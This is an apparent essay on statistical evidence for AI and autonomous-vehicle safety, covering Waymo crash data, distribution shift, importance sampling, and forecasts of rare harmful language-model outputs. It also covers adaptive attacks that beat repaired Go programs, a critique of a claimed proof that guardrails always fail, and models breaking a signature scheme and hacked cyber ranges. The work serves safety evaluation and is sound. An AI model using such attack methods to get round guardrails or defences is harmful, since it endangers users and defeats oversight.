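*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to self-driving cars, with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. To show with 95% confidence that they meet it, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the rate), according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on their work. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

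Such a record would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Proving a modest improvement takes far more driving. If the car is 20% safer, then over 5 billion miles human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the car about 44. A count of 44 is barely enough to rule out a true average of 55, so even then the developer has only about an even chance of a convincing result. Kalra and Paddock concluded that for deaths and injuries, test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

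Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has since driven about that far. By the end of June 2026, it had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had counted a little over 220 million, so at the same pace it would have passed 275 million in July.

This mileage is still too small to support claims about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, with about a one in twenty chance of causing none. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category because, it explains, the mileage is too small for a statistically significant comparison. The mileage falls even further short of what is needed to test the per-hour ceilings. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, they have driven for about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the hours needed for the European ceiling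 and less than 4% of those needed for Dietterich's.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so the same mileage supports much stronger claims about them. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Its figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.8, less than a seventh of 58. However, the count depends on police reports, and Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown if it has not obtained the report before publication. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

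All these figures pool many versions of the software. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a caution from the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer that the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare. That is a fair defence of pooling, but it also means that the mileage cannot certify any single version *v*. Waymo relies on a separate assessment of each release for that.

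In Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a neurosurgeon argues for putting many more driverless cars on the road quickly, just as doctors stop a medical trial early when the treatment works too well to withhold. The injury figures make this argument reasonable for the streets where the cars have already driven. But expansion takes the cars to other streets, and the more those streets differ from the old ones, the weaker the existing record is as evidence of safety there.

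### When the conditions change

Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, as Sataua reports, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Regulators then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Nobody was hurt, and the injury figures for city streets remain valid, but hundreds of millions of miles on those streets had not shown how the cars would respond to a closed freeway.

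A simple calculation shows how quickly a guarantee weakens. Suppose tests have shown that a system fails on at most one trip in 10,000, and 1% of its trips then take place in conditions about which nobody knows anything. It might fail on every one of those, so the upper limit on its failure rate becomes

> 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1.01%.

This limit is a hundred times the tested figure. More tests in the familiar conditions would hardly lower it, since it would stay at 1% even if they reduced the first term to zero. To keep the total below 2 in 10,000, the operator must hold the unknown share to about one trip in 10,000. A narrow operating domain with a strictly enforced boundary therefore strengthens the guarantee more than further testing inside it.

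The general form compares two probability distributions, *T* for the conditions in the tests and *U* for the conditions in use. For any set of conditions, such as all wet evenings, *T* and *U* each give a probability. The largest difference between these two probabilities, over all possible sets, is the total variation distance *d*(*T*, *U*). The conditions in which the system fails are one such set, *F*, and so

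> *U*(*F*) ≤ *T*(*F*) + *d*(*T*, *U*).

In the example, the unknown conditions have a probability of 0 in the tests and 1% in use, so *d* is 0.01 and the inequality again gives about 1%. Without further information, nobody can improve on this limit, since all the failures may occur in conditions that are more common in use than in the tests. A ceiling of 10⁻⁷ would require *d* to be below 10⁻⁷ as well. No one can compare two collections of street scenes that precisely, and scenes from spring and autumn in the same city probably differ by several per cent.

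We can set a tighter limit on the failure rate when the tests covered every condition at least a little. If no condition is more than *r* times as common in use as it was in the tests, then *U*(*F*) ≤ *r* × *T*(*F*). Suppose low sun made up 1% of the shuttle's tests but makes up 10% of its trips on a new route that runs west in the evening. The distance *d* is 0.09, so the first inequality allows a failure rate of about 9%. But *r* is 10, so the second allows only 0.1%. The rule of three explains the improvement. A limit of one failure in 10,000 requires 30,000 trials without a failure, and the 300 of them in low sun show that the shuttle fails there less than 1% of the time. For a condition with no tests, *r* is infinite and the second inequality sets no limit. An assessor with a fixed budget should therefore move some tests from the most common conditions to the rare ones.

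Tests may also provide information about conditions between the tested ones, provided the system behaves smoothly there. Dietterich proposes checking this by taking two neighbouring training examples, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and searching for the mixture of them at which the network's output differs most from the same mixture of its outputs for *x*₁ and *x*₂. If even the largest difference is small, the network behaves smoothly between the two examples. If it is large, engineers create a new example at that point, retrain the network and search again.

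Dietterich offers this as a thesis topic and warns that the search may not scale to large networks. The engineers would also have to mix meaningful quantities such as speeds and positions rather than images, because averaging two photographs does not produce a realistic street scene. A smooth output can still be wrong, too. When a traffic light changes from amber to red, the correct response changes abruptly, so a network whose output changes gradually will be wrong for part of the transition.

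### Estimating the share of the unseen

The calculation with 1% of unknown conditions assumed that someone knew the figure. An estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for wartime codebreaking can sometimes supply it. Suppose the shuttle's operator has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into types, such as a fallen branch, a loose dog or a parade. Many types occur again and again, but 40 of them have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event belongs to a type not yet in the log is

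> types seen once ÷ events seen = 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%.

This is because exactly 40 of the 10,000 events in the log are the only ones of their type. If the events arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last event was of a type not seen before was 40 in 10,000. The chance is almost the same for the next event. Random variation makes this estimate uncertain by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

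A log can therefore provide some information about the types of event missing from it. If the operator expects another 10,000 events next year, somewhat fewer than 40 new types should turn up. If nobody knows how the shuttle would respond to them, 0.4% replaces the 1% in the earlier calculation, as a rate per event instead of per trip.

The estimate depends on how finely the operator divides events into types. It would be zero if everything were classed as "obstacle", because no type would occur just once, and it would rise steeply if each breed of dog had its own type. The types therefore have to follow differences that affect the shuttle, and the operator may not know which those are. The estimate also counts all new types equally, including both a harmless balloon and a collapsed bridge.

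The method mainly assumes that the next event is independent of the logged ones and comes from the same source. This assumption fails when conditions change over time. A log kept from April to September may contain very few types seen only once, which would suggest that the shuttle has met nearly everything, even though it has not yet driven on ice. Clustered events cause a less obvious error. If a storm brings down twelve branches in one afternoon, the log gains twelve entries, so a rare type looks common and the estimate comes out too low. The method fails altogether against attackers, who can deliberately choose an unseen type.

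### Concentrating tests on failures

If failures are rare, most random tests pass and reveal little. Engineers can instead test dangerous situations directly. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests cover many years of fatal human mistakes in a short time, but they can't reveal mistakes that only software makes, because the police files used for the reconstructions contained no such crashes.

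Results from deliberately difficult tests also need a correction before they can give a failure rate for real use. The standard method is importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of condition *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. The assessor weights each failure at *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), adds up the weights and divides by the number of tests. Failures in conditions that the tests include too often count for proportionally less, and on average the result equals the failure rate in real use. The method misses failures in any condition with *q*(*x*) = 0, so the tests must have some chance of including every condition in which the system might fail.

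If half of 1,000 tests of the shuttle are run in low sun, which makes up 1% of real driving, each failure in low sun has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Five such failures, with none in other light, give an estimated failure rate of 5 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary random sampling would have put only about ten of the 1,000 tests in low sun, and most likely none would have failed. However, oversampling improves the estimate only for the conditions that were oversampled. The other 500 tests all passed, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary light, sixty times the estimated overall rate.

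In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate version to test a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator produced the images. The tests varied the steepness of the approach, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

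To decide where to test, Moss and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicts, for every combination of angle and distance, whether the network will fail and how uncertain the prediction is. Each round added three tests:

- one where the prediction was most uncertain;
- one at the edge of a predicted failure region;
- one inside such a region.

All three choices favoured combinations that are common on real approaches. The researchers refitted the model after each round. After the last round, they weighted its predictions over a fine grid by how often each combination occurs in real flight, then added up the predicted failures.

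Over 333 rounds, the network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests (57.2%). Moss and colleagues would have expected about six failures (0.6%) from plain random sampling. The share was high because the search was good at finding failures, so it does not measure how often the network fails. They estimated the actual failure rate at 0.58%, and this estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. Six failures from plain sampling would have given a 95% range of about 0.2% to 1.3%.

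Exploratory tests, the first kind, were essential because a search that stays near known failures can easily miss another group elsewhere. With 90 tests on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, a search that only refined the edges of predicted regions gave an estimate that was wrong by 94%. Using all three kinds of test reduced the error to below 4%.

The simulator's images must make the network fail in the same places as real ones would, and its probabilities must match how aircraft really approach. To check the images, Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe approaches and comparing the results with the simulator's. They also stress that the estimate depends largely on the assumed frequencies, which in their study were simple bell curves around a 3-degree approach. They recommend learning the frequencies from flight data.

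Moss and colleagues did not vary the weather, time of day, aircraft's roll or airport in their search, though they suggest that later studies could. Their grid therefore does not cover a misty evening approach, for example. The inequality for changed conditions applies here too, with the simulator as *T* and real flights as *U*. If the two differ by *d*, the assessor must add *d* to the simulated failure rate. A small difference may not matter much when that rate is 5.8 × 10⁻³, but at 10⁻⁸ it would make up almost all of the sum, and no improvement in the search could compensate for it.

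### One record for each situation

A car can collect evidence in service without putting anyone at risk if a new component runs in shadow mode, processing live sensor data without influencing the driving. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method for using such data. The method divides the operating domain into situations, for example by weather and time of day, and keeps a separate record for each. With *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, and no other knowledge, the estimated success rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2). The method also reports an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as observations accumulate. When the situation is uncertain, each observation is divided among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80% and that of dry weather is 20%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count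 for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues tried this on a standard object detector, using 10,000 photographs from American roads. The results below are for people in the pictures.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
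| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled data give a precise estimate of 65% for the detector's success rate, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22 people. The 95% range for its success rate there is roughly 10% to 44%, which suggests that it does much worse in fog. The evidence may be weaker than that range implies, because several people in one photograph share the same fog and are not independent trials. A miss also does not always mean danger. Herd and colleagues point out that a nearby pedestrian in full view matters more than a distant one who is mostly hidden, but they count both the same way.

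With separate records for each condition, an assessor can estimate the success rate for a different mix of conditions. If a new route had a tenth of its traffic in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the expected success rate would be 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 25%, or 61%. When Herd and colleagues combined all the situations in their original proportions, they got the same average as the pooled record but about 21 times the uncertainty, because some situations had contributed little evidence, which could not be seen in the pooled figure.

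The method doesn't use evidence from some situations to draw conclusions about others, so the number of situations soon becomes a problem. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, describe the conditions for a self-parking car by two levels of vehicle lighting, five of surrounding light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed. That makes 1,350 combinations. If the 24,650 observations of people in the photographs were spread evenly over them, each combination would have about 18. They link the conditions in a single network of probabilities, which can use the relations between conditions. Herd and colleagues avoid such a network because they consider it too difficult to build and maintain for a whole vehicle.

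Herd and colleagues also assume that the failure rate within each situation is constant and that the list of situations is complete. Their method never discounts old observations, so it can still assign high confidence to an outdated figure after the detector or the streets change. It also leaves out situations that nobody thought to define. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might flag some of these on the road, but they have no row in the table, so they don't count toward the average.

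### Forecasts from small tests of language models

Language models often handle far more requests in use than in testing. A developer may test a few thousand requests, while users send billions a day. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful test requests. By the rule of three, it could still answer up to 0.3% of similar requests, or 270 out of 90,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same number of test requests.

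Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request they usually refuse occasionally gets a harmful answer. Some researchers measure the probability of such an answer for each request, which they call the elicitation probability. Two requests that were both refused in testing may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. Counting refusals treats them as equal, although nearly all the danger comes from the first.

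Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably with the size of the set. If *p*(*n*) is the highest probability to expect among *n* requests, −log *p*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. This pattern follows from extreme value theory in statistics if the distribution of probabilities has a suitable tail. To make a forecast, they fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

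Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻³ among 1,000. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps halving, the highest probability will be about 3% among 10,000 requests and 18% among 100,000. A developer who had seen only refusals would have good reason to expect failures among larger numbers of requests, and could strengthen the safeguards before release.

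To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the responses of two Anthropic models from 2024 and of the same models before safety training. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and larger test sets gave more accurate forecasts. When they used 900 requests to predict for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

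The direction of an error also matters for safety. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test requests rather than only the most dangerous ones. Most of the measurements also substituted the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, for real harm. Computing this probability takes much less work than reading thousands of answers, but it doesn't show how much the answers would help someone do harm.

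These forecasts reach further than the rule of three because they make more assumptions. One is that the tail keeps its shape well beyond the tested range. The curve is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual request can shift all of it. Another assumption is that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones. In the experiment they did, because one prompt per substance produced both. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can bring tests closer to real use but does not account for changes over time. They also restrict their forecasts of misuse to people who do not adapt their requests to the model's defences.

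## Whether repairs close a known class of attack

Real attackers adapt to defences. An adaptive attack, designed or trained against the current defence, is the best way to test whether a repair has closed a whole class of attack or only the example that prompted it. The most thorough experiments of this kind use the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it should favour the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

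In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is ahead, and a search then explores the likely continuations. The number of positions it examines before each move, called visits, largely determines its strength. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the late 2023 version is stronger than any human with 64 or more visits per move.

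### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second network solely to beat KataGo. This network played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games and took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing as long as passing could still change the result. The repaired program was about as strong as before and could no longer lose in this way.

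They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo enclose a small group of the attacker's stones in a ring, while surrounding that ring from outside. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses all of it at once. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and still won 72% at ten million visits, although training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

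The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. Yet human experts have beaten KataGo by copying the attacker's method by hand, and the attack also worked on other leading programs without retraining. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness.

The two faults called for different repairs. The passing fault can be described exactly using the rules of the game, so a few lines of code could exclude it. Whether a ring is in danger depends on how the fighting around it will turn out. The program relies on its network to predict that, so the only obvious repair was to train the network to predict it better.

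### Three defences

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began this repair in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself started from hand-written positions with a ring in them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found further variants. The repaired networks defended well against the original attacker, which no longer won at all according to Tseng and colleagues.

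Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the repaired program. With 8% of the compute used for the defence, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using a slight variant of the old strategy. Such attackers win less often when KataGo examines more positions, which are counted as visits. After a year of this training, the December 2023 network lost 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

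The December network also lost to an unrelated "gift attack", in which it needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often against deeper search. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the cyclic attacker again, and it beat the network of May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

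Their second defence repeats the repair over nine rounds, starting from the unrepaired network of 2022. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker, and its final version also beat all the earlier attackers. The ninth attacker then won 42% of games against that final version at 65,536 visits.

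The researchers also trained an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the final network. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore protected KataGo against a new attacker, provided that it searched deeply. The protection also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, where the unrepaired 2022 network beat the hardened one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each.

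The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested this might be why it misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played against a vision transformer, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

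The table gives the results of the cyclic attackers. The last column compares the compute used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the network it faced.

| Network | Repair | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute relative to network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | – | 10% |
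| May 2023 | 5 months of ring positions | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year of ring positions | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years, with positions from the new attacks | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Hardened network | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | New design | – | 78% | 467% |

The 10% in the first row is a later estimate of the ratio that Wang and colleagues put at under 14%. The last row is weak evidence of how little compute such attacks need, because the transformer was trained only briefly.

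### What the repairs achieved

Every repair worked against the attack that the developers already had, but none protected against the whole class. Nearly all the successful attackers won by capturing a ring of stones. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur in KataGo's place could capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. The same defense works against all the cyclic variants, but the network had to learn to counter each one more or less separately.

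This is a problem for anyone who writes certificates, because people have to define the threat class. They naturally group attacks that look alike to them, but a network that has learned to resist some attacks in the class may not resist the others. Suppose an assessor had certified the December 2023 network against cyclic attacks because of its clean record against the original attacker. The retrained attacker would have proved the certificate false, and the certificate would not have covered the gift attack.

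The measured loss rates are only lower limits. Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's losses at the deepest setting rose from 27% to 56%, even though its developer had added examples of the latest attacks in the meantime. The network did not necessarily become weaker. The two attackers were trained on different schedules, and the second may just have found a better line of play. Three of the intermediate networks from the nine rounds seemed fairly safe from the attackers trained against them, until the ninth attacker beat them all. An assessor who stops after one failed attempt to break a repaired system may therefore mistake a weak attack for a successful repair.

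The repairs did increase the computation an attack requires. Tseng and colleagues measure this in GPU-days, each a day's work by one graphics processor of a standard type. The original cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days. The attackers that beat the developer's repaired networks took between 3,400 and 4,500, and the one that beat the hardened network took 7,300. Winning at deep search therefore took 1.5 to 3.3 times as much computation as before.

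These totals are for an attacker that starts from nothing, but attackers can build on each other's work. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network started from one that Wang and colleagues had trained a year earlier. Subtracting the compute used for that earlier training leaves about 300 GPU-days for the retraining, less than 1% of the 41,500 used to train the network. Once the first attack on a system is public, the compute needed for the next one may be a better guide to the system's safety than the compute needed for the first.

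It is still unclear why the weakness survives. The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes it, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help. They suspect the training method. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so if neither side attacks a ring properly, neither learns to defend one.

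The paper gives some grounds for optimism. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and over the nine rounds the search for attacks took 18 times as much compute as the repairs. If researchers could find varied attacks much faster, they might be able to train a network on enough of them for it to learn the general principle. But nine rounds were not enough in a game with exact rules and a clear winner, and few systems that need a certificate have either.

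### Later results

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more successful change of design in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They took 24 openings that already contain a ring from Wang and colleagues' published games and played each one 30 times against the original cyclic attacker. The mixed network lost 24% of these games, while a purely convolutional network of similar size lost 70%.

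The improvement is large and suggests that the mixed network recognizes rings better. The network also made much smaller errors in judging which stones would survive. But Ju and colleagues do not report retraining the attacker against their network, and KataGo's developer had already reduced the original attacker's wins to zero without closing the class of attack. The 24% is best compared with the 2.5% that the same attacker, before it was retrained, achieved against the pure transformer. Even that comparison is rough, because Ju and colleagues' games began with the ring already on the board.

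The pattern also appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies neural networks that help correct errors in quantum computers. A trained attacker made one such network fail in 91.2% of attempts. Training the network on these attacks cut the same attacker's success rate to 16.2% and lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch. Most of its successes came from a weak point that the first attacker had not exploited.

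Image recognition went through several such cycles years earlier. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes how training against simple attacks was followed by multi-step attacks, then a new defence, then attacks on that defence. According to the paper, this happens because each defence addresses a specific attack, while an attacker needs only one undefended route. The proved guarantee of Cohen and colleagues is an exception, but only within a small radius.

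### Vassilev's theorem

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said that a new proof shows no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system is robust against every adaptive prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules that stop a language model from answering forbidden requests. NIST concluded that developers should replace "one and done" security with constant monitoring and updating. The proof, by NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev, appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives it in full.

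Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of a result by the logician Kurt Gödel. It concerns checkers, which are programs that receive a statement and a proposed proof and accept only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Under the theorem, every checker has some true statement about forbidden prompts that it will never accept, whatever proof anyone offers. The argument has five steps.

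1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one gives another, longer one.
2. Choose a number *n*, say a million. Only finitely many computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts *x*, the following statement is true: "every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits".
3. Now write a search program. It goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some *x*. It then prints that *x* and stops.
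4. The search program is short. The number *n* appears in it once and takes up about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 for a million. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has 10,020.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would be a program of 10,020 bits that prints *x*, just after the checker had confirmed that every such program is longer than a million bits. This is impossible, so it never stops. The checker therefore accepts no proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

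This is essentially Chaitin's theorem, and it is sound. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, whereas a filter only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. For example, if an openly forbidden request is followed by a million random letters, almost certainly no short program prints the whole text, and no checker of ordinary size can prove that none does. A simple filter could still block the request because of its first sentence.

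The conclusion also fails for a filter that blocks every prompt. Such a filter is useless, but no forbidden prompt gets past it. A filter that allows only ten approved questions is just as secure and might be adequate for a ticket machine. The theorem holds for the checkers in both systems, so it cannot imply that either is open to attack.

The proof uses almost nothing specific to forbidden prompts. It would work unchanged for questions about the weather, since there are infinitely many of those too. In the third step, Vassilev also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts in order of length. Such a program could tell which prompts are forbidden, so it would be the perfect filter that he wants to prove impossible. Searching through all texts instead would repair this step, but then the proof would use only the fact that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts.

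Real language models accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Vassilev's second version of the theorem, which covers these models, has further problems. Vassilev separates two cases, and in one of them short programs can print every forbidden prompt. The statement about program length is then false for all of these prompts, and the checker correctly rejects it, yet Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem even though the theorem requires a true statement. In this version, *n* also cannot grow without limit, because a program that quotes a prompt is only a little longer than the prompt. Once *n* is well above the maximum length, the statement is false for every prompt.

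A finite set of prompts can also, in principle, be listed, and a filter that held the complete list of forbidden prompts would make no mistakes. A single rule can block any number of prompts, so Vassilev's remark that a policy has far fewer rules than there are prompts to block also proves nothing.

Another classical result, proved by Henry Rice in 1953, is closer to what NIST needs. It shows that no program can decide, for every other program, any non-trivial question about what that program computes. If a prompt may contain a program, and the policy forbids the prompt because of what the program would produce, then no filter can sort all such prompts correctly. But this rules out only a filter that never allows a forbidden prompt and never blocks a permitted one. A developer can still block everything harmful by also refusing whatever the filter cannot judge, but then it matters how many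 harmless users are turned away.

### What is left of the argument

The number of possible prompts remains a serious practical obstacle. Language models read text in units called tokens, each about four characters long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. A tester who had tried a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Vassilev is right that there are not enough resources on Earth to check them all, so no one can compile the list of forbidden prompts in practice.

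A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system insecure, however. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, yet engineers can prove that it gives the right answer for all of them, because multiplication has an exact definition and the circuit has a structure they can follow. A language filter has neither advantage. Vassilev gives the example of a request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use. The request may come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and no definition determines which of them is asking. The filter is also usually a learned network, so its behaviour on one request is weak evidence about its behaviour on a similar one.

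The remaining argument is from experience. The space is too large to search, the boundary is vague, and learned defences have repeatedly failed against new attacks from a class they had already encountered. The Go experiments support the last point much better than the theorem does, because they show repaired systems losing. They also show that vague language is not the only cause of these failures, since the rules of Go are exact.

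Vassilev's advice is sensible on these grounds. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) summarises it in three parts: red teams that constantly look for new adversarial prompts, updates that block each one they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The theorem cannot show that updates help, because it applies equally to the updated guardrails. Vassilev says only that a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. In Go, updates raised the effort needed for an attack severalfold at best, so preparing to limit damage and recover is the most important part of the advice for any system where one successful attack would do great harm.

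### How a fixed test ages

In the examples so far, attackers responded to changes in the defence. A safety result can also lose its value when the system stays the same, because attackers in general become more capable. Two cases from 2026 show how quickly this can happen.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the designers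 withdrew HAWK the next day.

Cryptographers usually state strength in bits, where *k* bits means that an attacker needs about 2*ᵏ* steps. Halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK had not changed during those two years, and the reviewers may have been accurate when they reported that they knew of no serious attack. Their finding depended on who had been looking and with what tools. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the discovery exposed no user's secrets, although the designers lost their candidate. If the discovery had come a few years after adoption, every product that relied on HAWK would have needed a replacement.

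The other case concerns attacks on computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

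The test conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The result therefore does not show that the same models would get into a company whose staff watch for intruders, or that a member of the public could make the released versions attempt it. But the institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in, and both models had to do original security research to succeed.

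A clean record against GPT-5.6 Sol would have given the owner of a similar network evidence of resistance to automated attack, but no useful evidence about the next models. The price of an attack matters as much as whether it succeeds. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues considers only novice attackers with less than $30,000, and what that money can buy changes even if the limit doesn't. At $168 a run, it would pay for almost 180 attempts on a network like the institute's.

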